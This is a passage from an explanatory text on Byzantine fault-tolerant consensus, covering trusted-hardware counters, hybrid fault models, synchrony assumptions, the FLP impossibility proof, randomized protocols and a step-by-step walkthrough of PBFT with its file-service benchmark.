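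To prove the positive result, Clement and colleagues turn any crash-tolerant protocol into a Byzantine-tolerant one with the same number of nodes. Each node numbers its messages using the non-equivocation mechanism and attaches every signed message it has sent and received. The receiver runs a copy of the sender's program on the messages the sender received and checks that it produces the same outputs. A faulty node can then only stop or behave as a correct node might have done. Clement and colleagues call this "clearly not a practical strategy", because receivers replay almost the whole history of the system.

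### Objections to trusted hardware

In *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (2023), Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues raise three objections to protocols that use trusted components to run on 2f + 1 replicas. Bessani and colleagues, several of whom designed such protocols, answer all three.

One objection is that clients may not get an answer. A quorum of f + 1 replicas may include f faulty ones, so perhaps only one correct replica has executed the request. The client needs f + 1 matching replies, and the faulty replicas can stay silent. Bessani and colleagues accept this, but they note that some protocols with 3f + 1 replicas have the same weakness when clients wait for more replies than usual. They propose that each replica, once it decides, send the others the decision with its proof. They calculate that with 500 requests in a batch, this adds 2% more messages per request for f = 10 and 5% for f = 30.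 For f = 30, it also adds 23% more data with requests of 1 kilobyte and 89% more with requests of 256 bytes, unless the replicas compress the proofs.

A more serious objection is that an attacker may be able to undermine safety by resetting the counter. Many of these protocols run the counter in Intel SGX, which isolates a piece of software from the rest of the computer. SGX can save the counter to disk in encrypted form, but it doesn't guarantee that it will later load the latest copy. An attacker who controls the machine can have the counter sign X as number 47, restore a copy saved at 46, and have it sign Y as number 47, which lets B equivocate again.

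Bessani and colleagues reply that the component never needs to write its counter and key to disk. If someone stops the component, it loses both and cannot continue, so its replica counts as one of the f faulty ones. For planned restarts, an administrator can transfer the state by hand. Keeping this state off disk protects against rollback, but a power failure that stops more than f components halts the service even after the machines recover. Some hardware stores counters permanently, but the common kind is slow.

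A trusted component no longer gives this protection if an attacker extracts its key. *DuoBFT* (2020) notes that a compromised trusted component is enough to break safety in this model. With three replicas, one broken counter brings back the original failure. DuoBFT guards against this by using 3f + 1 replicas, which gives up the saving in replicas, and collecting ordinary Byzantine quorums alongside the smaller ones. A decision confirmed by an ordinary quorum stays safe if the attacker has compromised the components of at most f replicas.

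The remaining objection, from Gupta and colleagues, is that a counter slows replicas down by forcing them to sign messages one after another, so they cannot work on many requests in parallel. Bessani and colleagues answer that replicas can divide requests among several counters and merge the results in a fixed order, as Hybster does. Most existing designs still sign in sequence within each counter.

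Gupta and colleagues prefer to keep 3f + 1 replicas and use trusted components to make them faster, as in their protocol Flexi-BFT. The table applies Bessani and colleagues' formulas for one decision when nothing fails, with f = 10. PBFT is the standard protocol that doesn't use trusted hardware.

| | PBFT | Flexi-BFT | MinBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas | 31 | 31 | 21 |
| Messages the leader handles | about 60 | about 30 | about 20 |
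| Signatures the busiest replica makes or checks | 21 | 21 | 11 |
| Uses of the trusted component in sequence | 0 | 1 | 2 |

MinBFT needs fewer machines and messages but uses its trusted counter twice per decision. It should perform better if the counter is fast, but a slow one could cancel the advantage. This comparison is based on operation counts, not measurements of running systems.

### Counting different faults separately

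Another way to save nodes is to assume that only some of the faults are Byzantine. *Modern Large-Scale Data Management Systems after 40 Years of Consensus* (Amiri, Agrawal and El Abbadi) describes several hybrid protocols that set separate limits for crashes and malicious faults. One of them, SeeMoRe, is meant for companies that combine their own servers with rented ones. It assumes that the company's servers can only crash and that the rented ones may be malicious.

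*Basilic* (2022) distinguishes three types of faulty node. It assumes at most t Byzantine nodes, which can do anything; at most d deceitful nodes, which try to make the correct nodes disagree but do not block a decision; and at most q benign nodes, which may fail to take part, for instance by crashing, but do not help cause disagreement. Basilic can solve consensus if and only if n > 3t + d + 2q.

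This follows from two conditions on h, the number of votes needed to decide.

- Safety: two groups of h votes share at least 2h − n nodes. This overlap must be larger than t + d, the number of nodes that might vote both ways, so h must be greater than (n + d + t)/2.
- Liveness: the t Byzantine and q benign nodes may not vote at all, so h can be at most n − q − t.

A suitable h can exist only if (n + d + t)/2 is less than n − q − t, which rearranges to n > 3t + d + 2q. With only Byzantine faults this gives n > 3t, and with only benign faults it gives n > 2q, the same bound as for crashes.

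For one fault of each type, n must be greater than 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, so seven nodes are needed. Safety requires h to be more than 4.5 and liveness requires it to be at most 5, so a decision takes five votes. With six nodes, h would have to be more than 4 but at most 4, which is impossible. If we counted all three faults as Byzantine, we would need ten nodes, three more than when we count the types separately.

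The system can use fewer nodes only if its faults are classified correctly. If the node expected to be benign in the seven-node system also votes both ways, two groups of five votes may share only the three faulty nodes, and the correct nodes may reach different decisions. With ten nodes and seven votes needed, any two groups share at least four nodes, so at least one shared node is correct and the correct nodes still agree.

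The requirement falls further if nodes may disagree temporarily before converging. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) cites Basilic's condition for this weaker goal as n > 2t + d + q, so one fault of each type requires five nodes.

### Nodes that follow their own interests

Basilic classifies nodes by what their faults do. The BAR model, which Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues introduced in 2005, also considers why a node deviates. It was designed for cooperative services whose nodes belong to different people, and it has three types of node:

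- Byzantine nodes may deviate in any way and for any reason.
- Altruistic nodes follow the protocol even when they would gain by deviating.
- Rational nodes deviate whenever it benefits them, and otherwise follow the protocol.

In a backup service whose members store one another's files, a member can save disk space by deleting other people's files while still using the service for its own. If everyone is tempted to do this, it makes little sense to assume that fewer than a third of the nodes will deviate. Treating the selfish members as correct is no better, because they may not follow the protocol.

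A protocol for the BAR model has to make cooperation the best choice for rational nodes. In the backup service, members might have to prove periodically that they still hold others' files, and lose access to their own if they cannot. Relaying messages needs similar incentives, because it uses bandwidth and mostly benefits others. If the incentives work, rational nodes behave like correct ones, and only the truly Byzantine nodes count towards f.

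This relies on the designers knowing what the nodes want. A member whom a competitor pays to disrupt the service may be rational, but the protocol's rewards and penalties don't account for that payment, so the member has to count as Byzantine.

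## What do the guarantees assume about how fast messages arrive?

The Dolev-Strong protocol discards an order that arrives a round late, so it is safe only if messages between correct nodes always arrive on time. On a real network a message can sit in a queue for seconds. Designers therefore state what they assume about delays, usually by choosing one of three models:

- Synchrony: every message between correct nodes arrives within a known time, written Δ.
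- Asynchrony: every message between correct nodes eventually arrives, but nothing limits how long it takes.
- Partial synchrony: a limit exists, but the nodes cannot rely on it from the start.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) introduced partial synchrony and defined it in two ways. In the first, the bound Δ on message delay always holds, but the nodes don't know its value. In the second, the nodes know Δ, but it holds only from some unknown moment on, called the global stabilization time (GST). Before GST, messages may arrive late or not at all.

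"Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony" compares each model to a game between a protocol designer and an adversary. Under synchrony, the adversary names Δ, the upper bound on message delay, and the designer then writes a protocol for that value. If Δ is unknown, the designer has to write the protocol before the adversary names Δ. With a global stabilization time (GST), the adversary names Δ, the designer writes the protocol, and the adversary then picks the moment from which Δ holds.

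Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that no real network keeps message delays within Δ forever after GST, but they point out that the bound only has to hold long enough for the nodes to decide.

### Why one possible crash can block a decision

In an asynchronous system, where messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, a node that waits for a silent peer may wait forever. If it goes ahead without the peer, the peer may be alive and have decided something else. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can rule out both outcomes.

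"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" proves that when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, every deterministic protocol that never produces conflicting decisions has a run in which no node ever decides. This holds even if no node is Byzantine, at most one crashes, and the network delivers every message exactly once. The protocol only has to ensure that some node eventually decides, that no two nodes decide differently, and that both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes.

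The proof uses snapshots of the whole system, each consisting of the internal state of every node and all the messages in transit. A snapshot is undecided if the nodes could still end up with either 0 or 1, depending on the order in which messages arrive. It is settled if only one outcome remains possible, even if no node can detect this yet. Now suppose some protocol always reaches a decision despite one crash.

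Such a protocol must have an undecided starting point, one from which either outcome is still possible. Take three nodes and the usual validity condition, so that inputs 000 lead to 0 and inputs 111 lead to 1. We can get from 000 to 111 by changing one input at a time: 000, 001, 011, 111. If the outcome were settled at all four starts, it would have to switch from 0 to 1 between two neighbours, say 001 and 011. These differ only in the second node's input. If that node crashed before doing anything, the other two would still have to decide, and they would see the same thing in both cases and make the same decision. So the two starts cannot be settled on different outcomes.

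Fischer and colleagues also show that if a message m is waiting for node p in any undecided snapshot, the network can deliver m, perhaps after some other messages, and leave the system still undecided. If this were false, delivering m would settle the outcome whenever it happened. Because both outcomes are still possible, delivering m would settle it on 0 at some points and on 1 at others. There would then be two snapshots, S and T, a single step apart, where delivering m settles the outcome on 0 at S and on 1 at T. The step from S to T would be the arrival of another message, m′, at some node q.

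- If q and p are different nodes, the two deliveries do not affect each other, and their order makes no difference to the result. But m followed by m′ leads to 0, while m′ followed by m leads to 1, which is a contradiction.
- If q and p are the same node, suppose that p stops at S. The other nodes must decide without it. Since p may only have been slow, m and m′ are still waiting for it. If p wakes up and receives m, the system is heading for 0. If p receives m′ and then m, it is heading for 1. The others have already decided, yet both outcomes are still possible, which is again a contradiction.

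The outcome can never depend on a single step by one node, because that node might crash before taking the step, and the others would then have to decide without it.

The network can therefore keep the system undecided forever. It takes the nodes in turn and delivers each one's oldest message at a point that leaves both outcomes open. No node crashes and every message arrives, but no node ever decides. The protocol fails only because it has to allow for a crash.

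The difficulty comes from nodes that crash during a run. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the nodes are working at the start and none crashes later. In *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer extended the impossibility to systems that are only partly asynchronous. A deterministic protocol cannot tolerate even one crash unless there are limits on both message delay and how much faster one node can run than another.

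Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of solving consensus in practice. They suggested more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement, such as termination with probability 1. The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists both approaches, along with failure detectors, which identify nodes that seem to have crashed, and stronger ways of synchronizing nodes.

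### Tossing coins

The endless run requires the network to deliver messages in exactly the wrong order at every step, which is possible because a deterministic node's reactions are predictable. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, made them unpredictable by letting nodes toss coins. Decentralized Thoughts (2022) sets out his protocol for n = 2f + 1 nodes, of which up to f may crash. Each node starts with a value of 0 or 1 and repeats the following round:

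1. Send your value to everyone, and wait for f + 1 values.
2. If they are all the same, vote for that value. If not, cast a blank vote. Wait for f + 1 votes.
3. If all the votes name the same value, decide it. If only some of them name a value, adopt it. If all are blank, toss a coin to choose your next value.

Two nodes can never vote for different values in the same round. Each would need to have seen its value from f + 1 nodes, and any two groups of that size share a node, which sent only one value. If a node decides 1, it has seen f + 1 votes for 1, so every other node sees at least one of those votes and adopts 1. All nodes then start the next round with 1 and decide it.

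If all the votes are blank, the nodes may toss different values and have to try again. Three coins match with probability 1/4, so three nodes have about a 0.3% chance of tossing for 20 rounds without a match. An endless run is still possible, but its probability is zero. Ben-Or proved that this holds even if the adversary who schedules the messages knows everything about the system. The protocol can be very slow with many nodes, since 31 coins match only about once in a billion rounds. Later protocols therefore use a common coin, a procedure that gives all the nodes the same random bit.

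Ben-Or's version for Byzantine faults needs more than 5f nodes to tolerate f faulty ones. *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols* (1985), by Bracha and Toueg, showed that it is necessary and sufficient for more than two thirds of the nodes to be correct. Bracha's *Asynchronous byzantine agreement protocols* (1987) reaches agreement with probability 1 even if the faulty nodes and the network cooperate to prevent it.

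Bracha's main tool is reliable broadcast, which stops a faulty node from getting different messages accepted by different peers. Each node repeats to everyone the first message it receives from the sender. With four nodes, a message needs three repeats before nodes start confirming it. Two conflicting messages cannot both get three, because the two groups would share a correct node, which repeats only one message. The confirmations ensure that if one correct node accepts the message, all of them do.

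HoneyBadgerBFT (Miller et al., 2016) is a protocol for replicated services that makes no assumption about message delays. It uses reliable broadcast and a common coin, and with n replicas it takes on the order of log n rounds on average.

### Waiting for the network to settle

Dwork and colleagues kept their protocols deterministic and weakened the termination guarantee instead. Their protocols are safe however slow the messages are, but they guarantee a decision only once messages arrive within the bound Δ.

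A protocol that solves the problem under partial synchrony is safe at all times. Suppose it could produce two conflicting decisions on an asynchronous network. The network could stabilize just after the second decision. That would be a valid run under partial synchrony, so the protocol would have failed there too.

Their protocol for Byzantine nodes with signatures needs n = 3f + 1 nodes, which take turns to propose a value. With four nodes and one fault, it works as follows:

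1. The proposer collects signed statements from three nodes that they can accept its value.
2. It sends the value to everyone, together with these statements as proof.
3. A node that receives a valid proof locks the value, which means that it will not accept any other, and confirms this to the proposer.
4. The proposer decides once it has three confirmations.

At least two of the three nodes that confirmed are correct and stay locked. A different value would also need three nodes to accept it, but only the faulty node and one correct node still can. A locked node releases its lock only if it sees a valid proof, from the same turn or a later one, for a different value. After a decision, no such proof can come from a later turn.

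Before GST, proposals may fail because messages are late. After GST, the correct nodes exchange their locks and a correct proposer succeeds. All correct nodes decide within 4(n + 1) rounds of GST, which is 20 rounds for four nodes.

If Δ is unknown, each round gives messages one more unit of time to arrive than the round before. The rounds eventually become longer than Δ, and the protocol then works as it does after GST. This paper won the 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing, and according to the prize citation, the model gave practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems.

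### Deriving 3f + 1 from quorums

A node in a synchronous system can wait for time Δ and then conclude that any node it hasn't heard from is faulty. Under the other two models it has no such deadline. Since f faulty nodes might stay silent forever, it must be ready to continue after n − f replies. But the silent nodes may be correct and just slow, in which case up to f of the replies come from faulty nodes.

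As *Simple-IT* (2026) puts it, any set of n − f nodes is a quorum. Two quorums of this size share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f nodes. To be sure of including a correct node, the overlap must have at least f + 1 members:

n − 2f ≥ f + 1, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 1.

If nodes can only crash, one shared node is enough, so the condition is n − 2f ≥ 1, or n ≥ 2f + 1.

Dwork and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better, even with signatures. Suppose a protocol tolerates one Byzantine fault among three nodes, A, B and C, and consider three runs.

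- C has crashed, and A and B both have input 0. They must decide without C. The decision has to be 0, because C might be alive, correct and also holding 0, with all its messages delayed. Say that A decides after 5 seconds.
- A has crashed, and B and C both have input 1. By the same reasoning they decide 1, and C does so after, say, 8 seconds.
- All three are running, A has input 0 and C has input 1, but B is a traitor. Messages between A and C take more than 8 seconds. B sends A exactly what it sent in the run where C had crashed, and sends C exactly what it sent in the run where A had crashed.

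In the last run, neither A nor C can tell that the other is alive, so A decides 0 after 5 seconds and C decides 1 after 8 seconds. B has signed everything with its own key and forged nothing. Once A and C can hear each other, they can compare B's signed messages and prove that B is faulty, but they have already decided. With a known Δ, they could have waited for each other's messages before deciding.

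The same argument covers any n up to 3f, with three groups of at most f nodes in place of A, B and C.

### The bounds together

The table gives the smallest number of nodes that can reach consensus when each node has its own input and up to f nodes are faulty (f ≥ 1). It combines the results of Dwork and colleagues with the summary in *Granular Synchrony* (Giridharan, Abraham and colleagues, 2024).

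| Fault type | Signatures | Synchrony | Partial synchrony | Asynchrony, deterministic | Asynchrony, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | not needed | f + 1 | 2f + 1 | impossible | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine | yes | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine | no | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible | 3f + 1 |

Signatures reduce the number of nodes needed only under synchrony. If the nodes need only agree on what a single sender said, as in Dolev-Strong, signatures and synchrony together allow any number of faults. Under partial synchrony, Dwork and colleagues avoid signatures by having nodes repeat the messages they receive, which requires extra messages but no extra nodes. Randomization makes a decision possible under asynchrony but does not reduce the number of nodes needed.

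Since these limits are fixed, recent work has focused on making protocols more efficient. *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (2026) gives a synchronous protocol that works as long as fewer than half the nodes are faulty, and the number of rounds it takes grows only with how many nodes actually fail. Its asynchronous protocol requires that fewer than a third of the nodes be faulty and takes a constant number of rounds on average.

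### When the timing assumption fails

Suppose the commander in a Dolev-Strong run is a traitor and sends a signed "attack" only to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 accepts it and immediately forwards it to Lieutenant 2, but the message takes longer than Δ and arrives after the last round. Lieutenant 1 attacks and Lieutenant 2 retreats. The late message has broken agreement even though only one node is faulty, which is within the protocol's limit.

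If a message takes longer than Δ to arrive, we could count its sender or receiver as faulty, so that the protocol's guarantee technically still holds. But Dwork and colleagues point out that if Δ is too small, all the nodes could soon count as faulty, and a guarantee about correct nodes would then apply to none of them.

A large Δ is safer but slower, because synchronous protocols wait for Δ even when messages arrive quickly. *Message Size Matters* (Milošević, Cason and colleagues, 2025) reports that designers have set Δ to 50 times the longest delay measured on a local network, or to the delay that 99.99% of messages stay under. The researchers measured delays on two commercial clouds over three months. Between five distant Amazon regions, 99.99% of 2-kilobyte messages arrived within 198 milliseconds, but the slowest took 2.0 seconds. For 128-kilobyte messages, the figures were 1.4 and 7.3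 seconds.

These figures make the 99.99% rule look risky. If each of 100 nodes sends a message to every other, a round consists of 9,900 messages, so on average about one per round would be late. Most late messages would do no harm, but a protocol that needs Δ for safety has no protection against a harmful one.

A partially synchronous protocol pauses during the same delay. Votes arrive late, no node collects a quorum, and the nodes keep their locks until the network recovers. The tradeoff is that it can tolerate only 33 faulty nodes out of 100, while a synchronous protocol can tolerate 49.

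An attacker may be able to prolong the pause. *Falcon* (2025) recounts that Miller and colleagues showed that network attacks can stop partially synchronous protocols from making progress. Many of these protocols rely on one node at a time to coordinate the others. An attacker who can delay that node's messages until the others time out and replace it can then do the same to its replacement. Randomized asynchronous protocols do not use timeouts, so this attack does not work on them.

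### Models between the standard ones

Several recent models try to describe real networks more closely, and some allow more faults. Milošević and colleagues assume that messages of up to 4 kilobytes always arrive within Δ, while larger ones do so only after GST. Their protocol, AlterBFT, depends only on the small messages for safety, so it tolerates any minority of faulty nodes. In tests across distant regions, its latency was 1.5 to 14.9 times lower than that of synchronous protocols. It still needs a safe value of Δ for small messages, though, and the slowest 2-kilobyte message between the two cloud providers took 4.6 seconds, about four times the 99.99th percentile.

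Giridharan and colleagues distinguish between links instead of messages. Links within a data centre are usually reliable enough to count as synchronous, unlike links across the internet. In their model, some links always respect Δ and others do so only after GST, and the nodes do not need to know which are which. If every pair of nodes has a synchronous link to at least one of the other two, four nodes can survive two crashes, which requires five nodes under ordinary partial synchrony. Any two nodes that form a quorum will receive messages in time from a third, and any three nodes include at least one member of every pair.

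Two protocols keep the 3f + 1 bound without assuming that the network eventually stabilizes permanently. *Kudzu* (2025) allows the network to alternate between good and bad periods, and guarantees progress only in the good ones. *Cassandra* (2026) allows the network to split repeatedly into groups that cannot reach each other, and guarantees partial progress within a group whose correct members can exchange messages within Δ.

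*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu, Roughgarden and Zanolini, 2025) defines x-partial synchrony, in which at most a fraction x of any sufficiently long period is asynchronous. Synchrony is the case x = 0, and partial synchrony is x = 1. The paper uses this model to study whether correct nodes can prove who caused a stall. This is harder than proving who caused a disagreement, because a node that votes twice leaves two signed votes, whereas a silent node looks just like one with a slow connection.

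They show that such proof is possible if and only if x is less than 1/2 and fewer than half the nodes are faulty. In their protocol, nodes that see no progress blame the nodes they have not heard from. A majority never blames a correct node while the network works, so if the network works more than half the time, any node that a majority blames in more than half of the periods must be faulty. The full protocol refines this rule so that it always identifies at least one faulty node. With 300 nodes, up to 120 of them faulty, and x = 1/3, it can identify close to 80 of them.

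*Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues, 2025) puts no limit on message delays but assumes that messages arrive in random order instead of the worst possible one. In each step, the network picks a sender and a receiver at random and delivers the oldest message between them. An earlier version picked messages at random, which let a faulty node bias the order by flooding the network.

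Random message order replaces the coin tosses, so deterministic nodes can reach agreement with probability 1 when n = 3f + 1. With n = 2f + 1, they are certain to decide, and adding rounds can make the chance of a wrong decision as small as the designer likes. Danezis and colleagues know of asynchronous protocols that have run without a coin on wide-area networks for long periods without getting stuck, which their model would explain. *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (2026) uses the same model to let small committees confirm a broadcast, and shows that this is impossible under full asynchrony with the same fault tolerance. But an attacker who can delay chosen messages would violate the assumption that messages arrive in random order. With n = 2f + 1, such an attacker could threaten safety as well as progress.

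## How does Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance order requests, step by step?

The protocols of Dwork and colleagues settle a single value, but a replicated service has to settle a long series of them because its replicas must process every request in the same order. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol for this, called PBFT. It runs on 3f + 1 replicas, and late messages can stall it but cannot make correct replicas disagree. Liskov's *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* presents PBFT as an extension of a protocol that her group at MIT developed in the 1980s to survive crashes. A 2020 post on the blog muratbuffalo, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, calls PBFT the grandfather of most later Byzantine protocols.

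Two earlier systems with the same aim, Rampart and SecureRing, removed replicas from the group when they seemed faulty. An attacker who controlled one replica could slow correct ones until the others expelled them, which would increase the faulty share of the group. PBFT never expels a replica and only changes which one is in charge.

### One request without faults

In this example, four replicas, R0 to R3, each hold a copy of a bank account with a balance of 100, and one of them may be faulty (n = 4, f = 1). The replicas work in numbered views. In each view one replica, the primary, proposes the order of requests, and the others are its backups. R0 is the primary in view 0, R1 in view 1, and so on in rotation.

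A client wants to withdraw 80. Call this request X.

1. Request: the client signs X, together with a timestamp, and sends it to R0. Replicas keep the timestamp of each client's last request, so a repeated message doesn't withdraw the money twice.
2. Pre-prepare: R0 gives X a sequence number, say 1, and sends it to the backups with a signed message. The message contains the view number, the sequence number and a digest of X, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint. Each backup checks the signatures and the digest. It also checks that it is in view 0, that the number lies within a permitted window, and that it has not accepted a different request as number 1 in this view.
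3. Prepare: a backup that accepts the pre-prepare stores it and sends a signed prepare message with the same details to all the other replicas. A replica has prepared X once it holds X, the pre-prepare and 2f = 2 matching prepares from different backups. A backup counts its own, so R1 needs one more, from R2 or R3.
4. Commit: a replica that has prepared X sends a commit message to all the others. It has committed X once it holds 2f + 1 = 3 matching commits, including its own.
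5. Reply: a replica that has committed X executes it as soon as it has executed every request with a lower number, and sends the result to the client. The client accepts a result when f + 1 = 2 replicas have sent the same one, because at least one of them is correct.

With no faults, this takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 12 + 4 = 29 messages. If one backup is silent, the request still completes, because the other three replicas can supply all the votes needed.

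The pre-prepare and the two prepares come from three different replicas, which together form a quorum. Any two such quorums share a correct replica, which accepts only one request per number in a view, so two replicas cannot prepare different requests as number 1 in the same view. The three messages also form a prepared certificate, which a replica can show to others as proof that it prepared the request.

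### What goes wrong without the commit phase

The prepare phase fixes the order within one view, but the primary may change. Suppose replicas executed a request as soon as they had prepared it, and the rest of the protocol stayed the same. A second client has a request, Y, to withdraw 50 from the same account.

R0 proposes X as number 1, and all three backups send prepares. R3 receives the others' prepares, executes X and records a balance of 20. Then the network slows down, so the prepares on their way to R0, R1 and R2 do not arrive, and nothing gets to or from R3. R1 and R2 time out, R0 joins them, and the three move to view 1. The new primary, R1, looks for certificates among the three, finds none, and assigns number 1 to Y. R0, R1 and R2 prepare Y, execute it and record a balance of 50.

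The replicas now hold different balances, although all four have followed the protocol. If R0 is in fact faulty, it and R3 both report to the first client that X succeeded, while R1 and R2 report to the second client that Y did. Each client has two matching replies, and the account has paid out 130.

With the commit phase, R3 prepares X but never collects three commits, so it does not execute X. When the network recovers, R3 joins view 1 and accepts Y as number 1, and X gets a later number. Michael explains in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, University of Washington lecture slides, that three commits prove that every quorum of three contains at least one correct replica holding the prepared certificate. The next primary must receive messages from such a quorum, so it cannot miss a request with three commits.

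### A primary that equivocates

Now suppose R0 is faulty from the start and tries to make the replicas disagree about the order of X and Y. It tells R1 and R2 that X is number 1, and it tells R3 that Y is number 1.

R1 and R2 exchange prepares for X, and with R0's pre-prepare each has a certificate. R3 sends a prepare for Y, but no other backup will send a matching one. To commit X, R1 and R2 need a third commit message, which only R0 can send.

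- If R0 sends it to both, they execute X, and the client gets its two matching replies. R3 cannot execute number 1 and falls behind until it copies the missing state from the others.
- If R0 sends it only to R1, then R1 executes X and R2 does not. The service stalls, the backups time out, and the view change carries X over as number 1, so R2 later executes the same request.
- If R0 sends it to nobody, no correct replica executes anything in view 0. The view change again picks up the certificate for X.

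R0 could also send X to R1, Y to R2 and nothing to R3. No backup then finds a matching prepare, so progress stalls and the backups start a view change with no prepared request to carry over. The backups don't have to work out that R0 lied in any of these cases.

R0 can still put Y ahead of X if it proposes that order to every backup, because the protocol guarantees a single order, not necessarily the order in which the requests arrived. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, Castro and Liskov's longer 2002 account, describes a limit on this power. Backups queue waiting requests and stop their timers only when the first request in the queue has executed, so a primary cannot serve some clients and ignore others indefinitely.

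### A primary that goes silent

If R0 stops responding, the client gets no reply and sends X to all the replicas. The backups forward it to R0 and start their timers. When the timers run out, R1, R2 and R3 stop taking part in view 0 and send one another view-change messages for view 1. Each message contains the sender's latest stable checkpoint (a saved state that a quorum has confirmed) and the prepared certificate for each later request the sender has prepared.

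R1, the primary of view 1, needs valid view-change messages from 2f = 2 other replicas. It then sends a new-view message containing those two messages and its own, along with a new pre-prepare for each sequence number in use. Suppose the latest checkpoint covers requests up to 100, R2 has certificates for 101 and 103, and R3 has one for 101 only. R1 must propose the same requests again as 101 and 103. Nobody has a certificate for 102, so R1 fills it with a null request that does nothing. If R0 had proposed a request as 102 but nobody prepared it, that request gets a new number.

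The backups repeat R1's calculation from the three messages and reject the new view if the result differs. If it matches, they run the prepare and commit phases again for each sequence number, without re-executing requests they have already executed.

A request that a correct replica has committed cannot be lost in this process. Suppose R2 committed X as number 101 in view 0. It had three commit messages, at least two of them from correct replicas holding a certificate for X. There are only four replicas, so these two must overlap with the three whose messages R1 uses, and at least one of those messages contains a certificate for X. R1 cannot leave it out, because the backups check. A faulty replica cannot offer a rival certificate from view 0, because no other request could have gathered one for that number.

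The same reasoning applies to later views. If certificates from several views exist for one number, the new primary must use the most recent. After X commits, every new view proposes X again for number 101, so more recent certificates for that number are also for X. The only exception is when a stable checkpoint already covers number 101, in which case the saved state includes the effect of X.

If the timers ran out too early, the replicas would keep changing views and never execute anything. A replica that has asked for view 1 therefore waits until three replicas have done so before it starts timing the new primary. If the new primary also fails, the replica asks for view 2 and doubles the timeout. The timeout eventually exceeds the real message delay, unless delays keep growing faster than the timeouts. A faulty backup cannot force a view change alone, because that takes requests from at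 least f + 1 = 2 replicas. Because the primary rotates, faulty replicas can be primary for at most f views in a row.

### Checkpoints and the log window

Replicas have to keep their certificates in case of a view change, so their logs would grow forever. To prevent this, each replica takes a checkpoint at regular intervals, for example after every 100 requests, and sends the others a signed digest of its state. When it holds 2f + 1 = 3 matching digests, the checkpoint is stable, and the replica deletes all messages about earlier requests. At least two of the three senders are correct, so a replica that has fallen behind can always find two that report the same state. It then copies the parts it lacks from any replica and checks them against the digest. R3 catches up this way after the equivocation described above.

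The latest stable checkpoint also sets the window of permitted sequence numbers. If the checkpoint is at 400 and the window is 200 wide, replicas accept messages only for numbers 401 to 600. Without this limit, a faulty primary could use up the available sequence numbers by proposing a very large one.

### Message authentication codes

Signatures were the main bottleneck in earlier systems. Castro and Liskov report that a 200 MHz Pentium Pro took 43 milliseconds to make a signature and 0.6 milliseconds to check one, while a message authentication code (MAC) took about 0.01 milliseconds. A MAC is a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with one receiver, who recomputes the tag to check it. A message to several replicas therefore carries one tag for each.

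If R1 sends R2 a message with a valid MAC, R2 cannot use the MAC to prove to R3 what R1 sent, because R2 has the same key and could have made the MAC itself. This matters most in a view change, where replicas show one another messages they received from others. The 1999 implementation therefore used MACs for all messages except view-change and new-view messages, which it signed.

By 2002 Castro and Liskov had dropped those signatures too. In the later design, a view-change message lists which requests the sender has prepared and which it has only accepted, without proof of either. The new primary proposes a request again only if a replica reports having prepared it and f + 1 replicas report having accepted it in the same view or a later one, so at least one correct replica confirms the claim. Replicas also send the new primary acknowledgements of one another's view-change messages, so it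 can show that it did not invent those messages.

Other optimizations reduce communication. Under heavy load, the primary assigns one sequence number to a batch of requests. One replica sends the client the full result, while the others send only its digest. Replicas can also execute a request once they have prepared it, before committing, if the client waits for 2f + 1 = 3 matching replies instead of two. Three matching replies show that a quorum has prepared the request, so it will eventually commit. Executing early cuts the delay from five message steps to four. If a view change replaces the request before it commits, the replicas return to a checkpoint.

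### The file service and its 3%

To show that the protocol was practical, Castro and Liskov built BFS, a replicated version of NFS, the standard protocol for reading and writing files on a remote server. They tested it with four replicas and one client, all 133 MHz workstations on an isolated 10-megabit network. They used the Andrew benchmark, which imitates a programmer's work by creating directories, copying source files, inspecting and reading them, and compiling the result. The table gives the mean total time over ten runs.

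| System | Replicas | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| BFS | 4 | 64.5 |
| Standard NFS in Digital Unix | 1 | 62.5 |
| BFS without replication | 1 | 51.1 |

BFS was 3% slower than the commercial file system and 26% slower than an unreplicated version of itself. The 26% is the better measure of the overhead of Byzantine fault tolerance here. The commercial server writes changed data to disk before answering certain requests, while BFS relies on the other replicas to preserve the data, and the time this saves hides much of the protocol's overhead. Even the 26% depends on how much work the server does. An operation that does nothing took 3.35 milliseconds with replication and 0.82 without.

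The experiments included no view changes because the library did not yet implement them. It also did not retransmit lost messages. Castro and Liskov argue that these gaps don't affect the results, because the rest of the protocol was complete and they had proved the whole algorithm correct. That is fair for speed in normal operation, but the 3% figure doesn't measure speed while a replica misbehaves. The benchmark also had only one client and tolerated only one fault. Castro and Liskov do mention a software bug that struck replicas independently, and say the service kept working.

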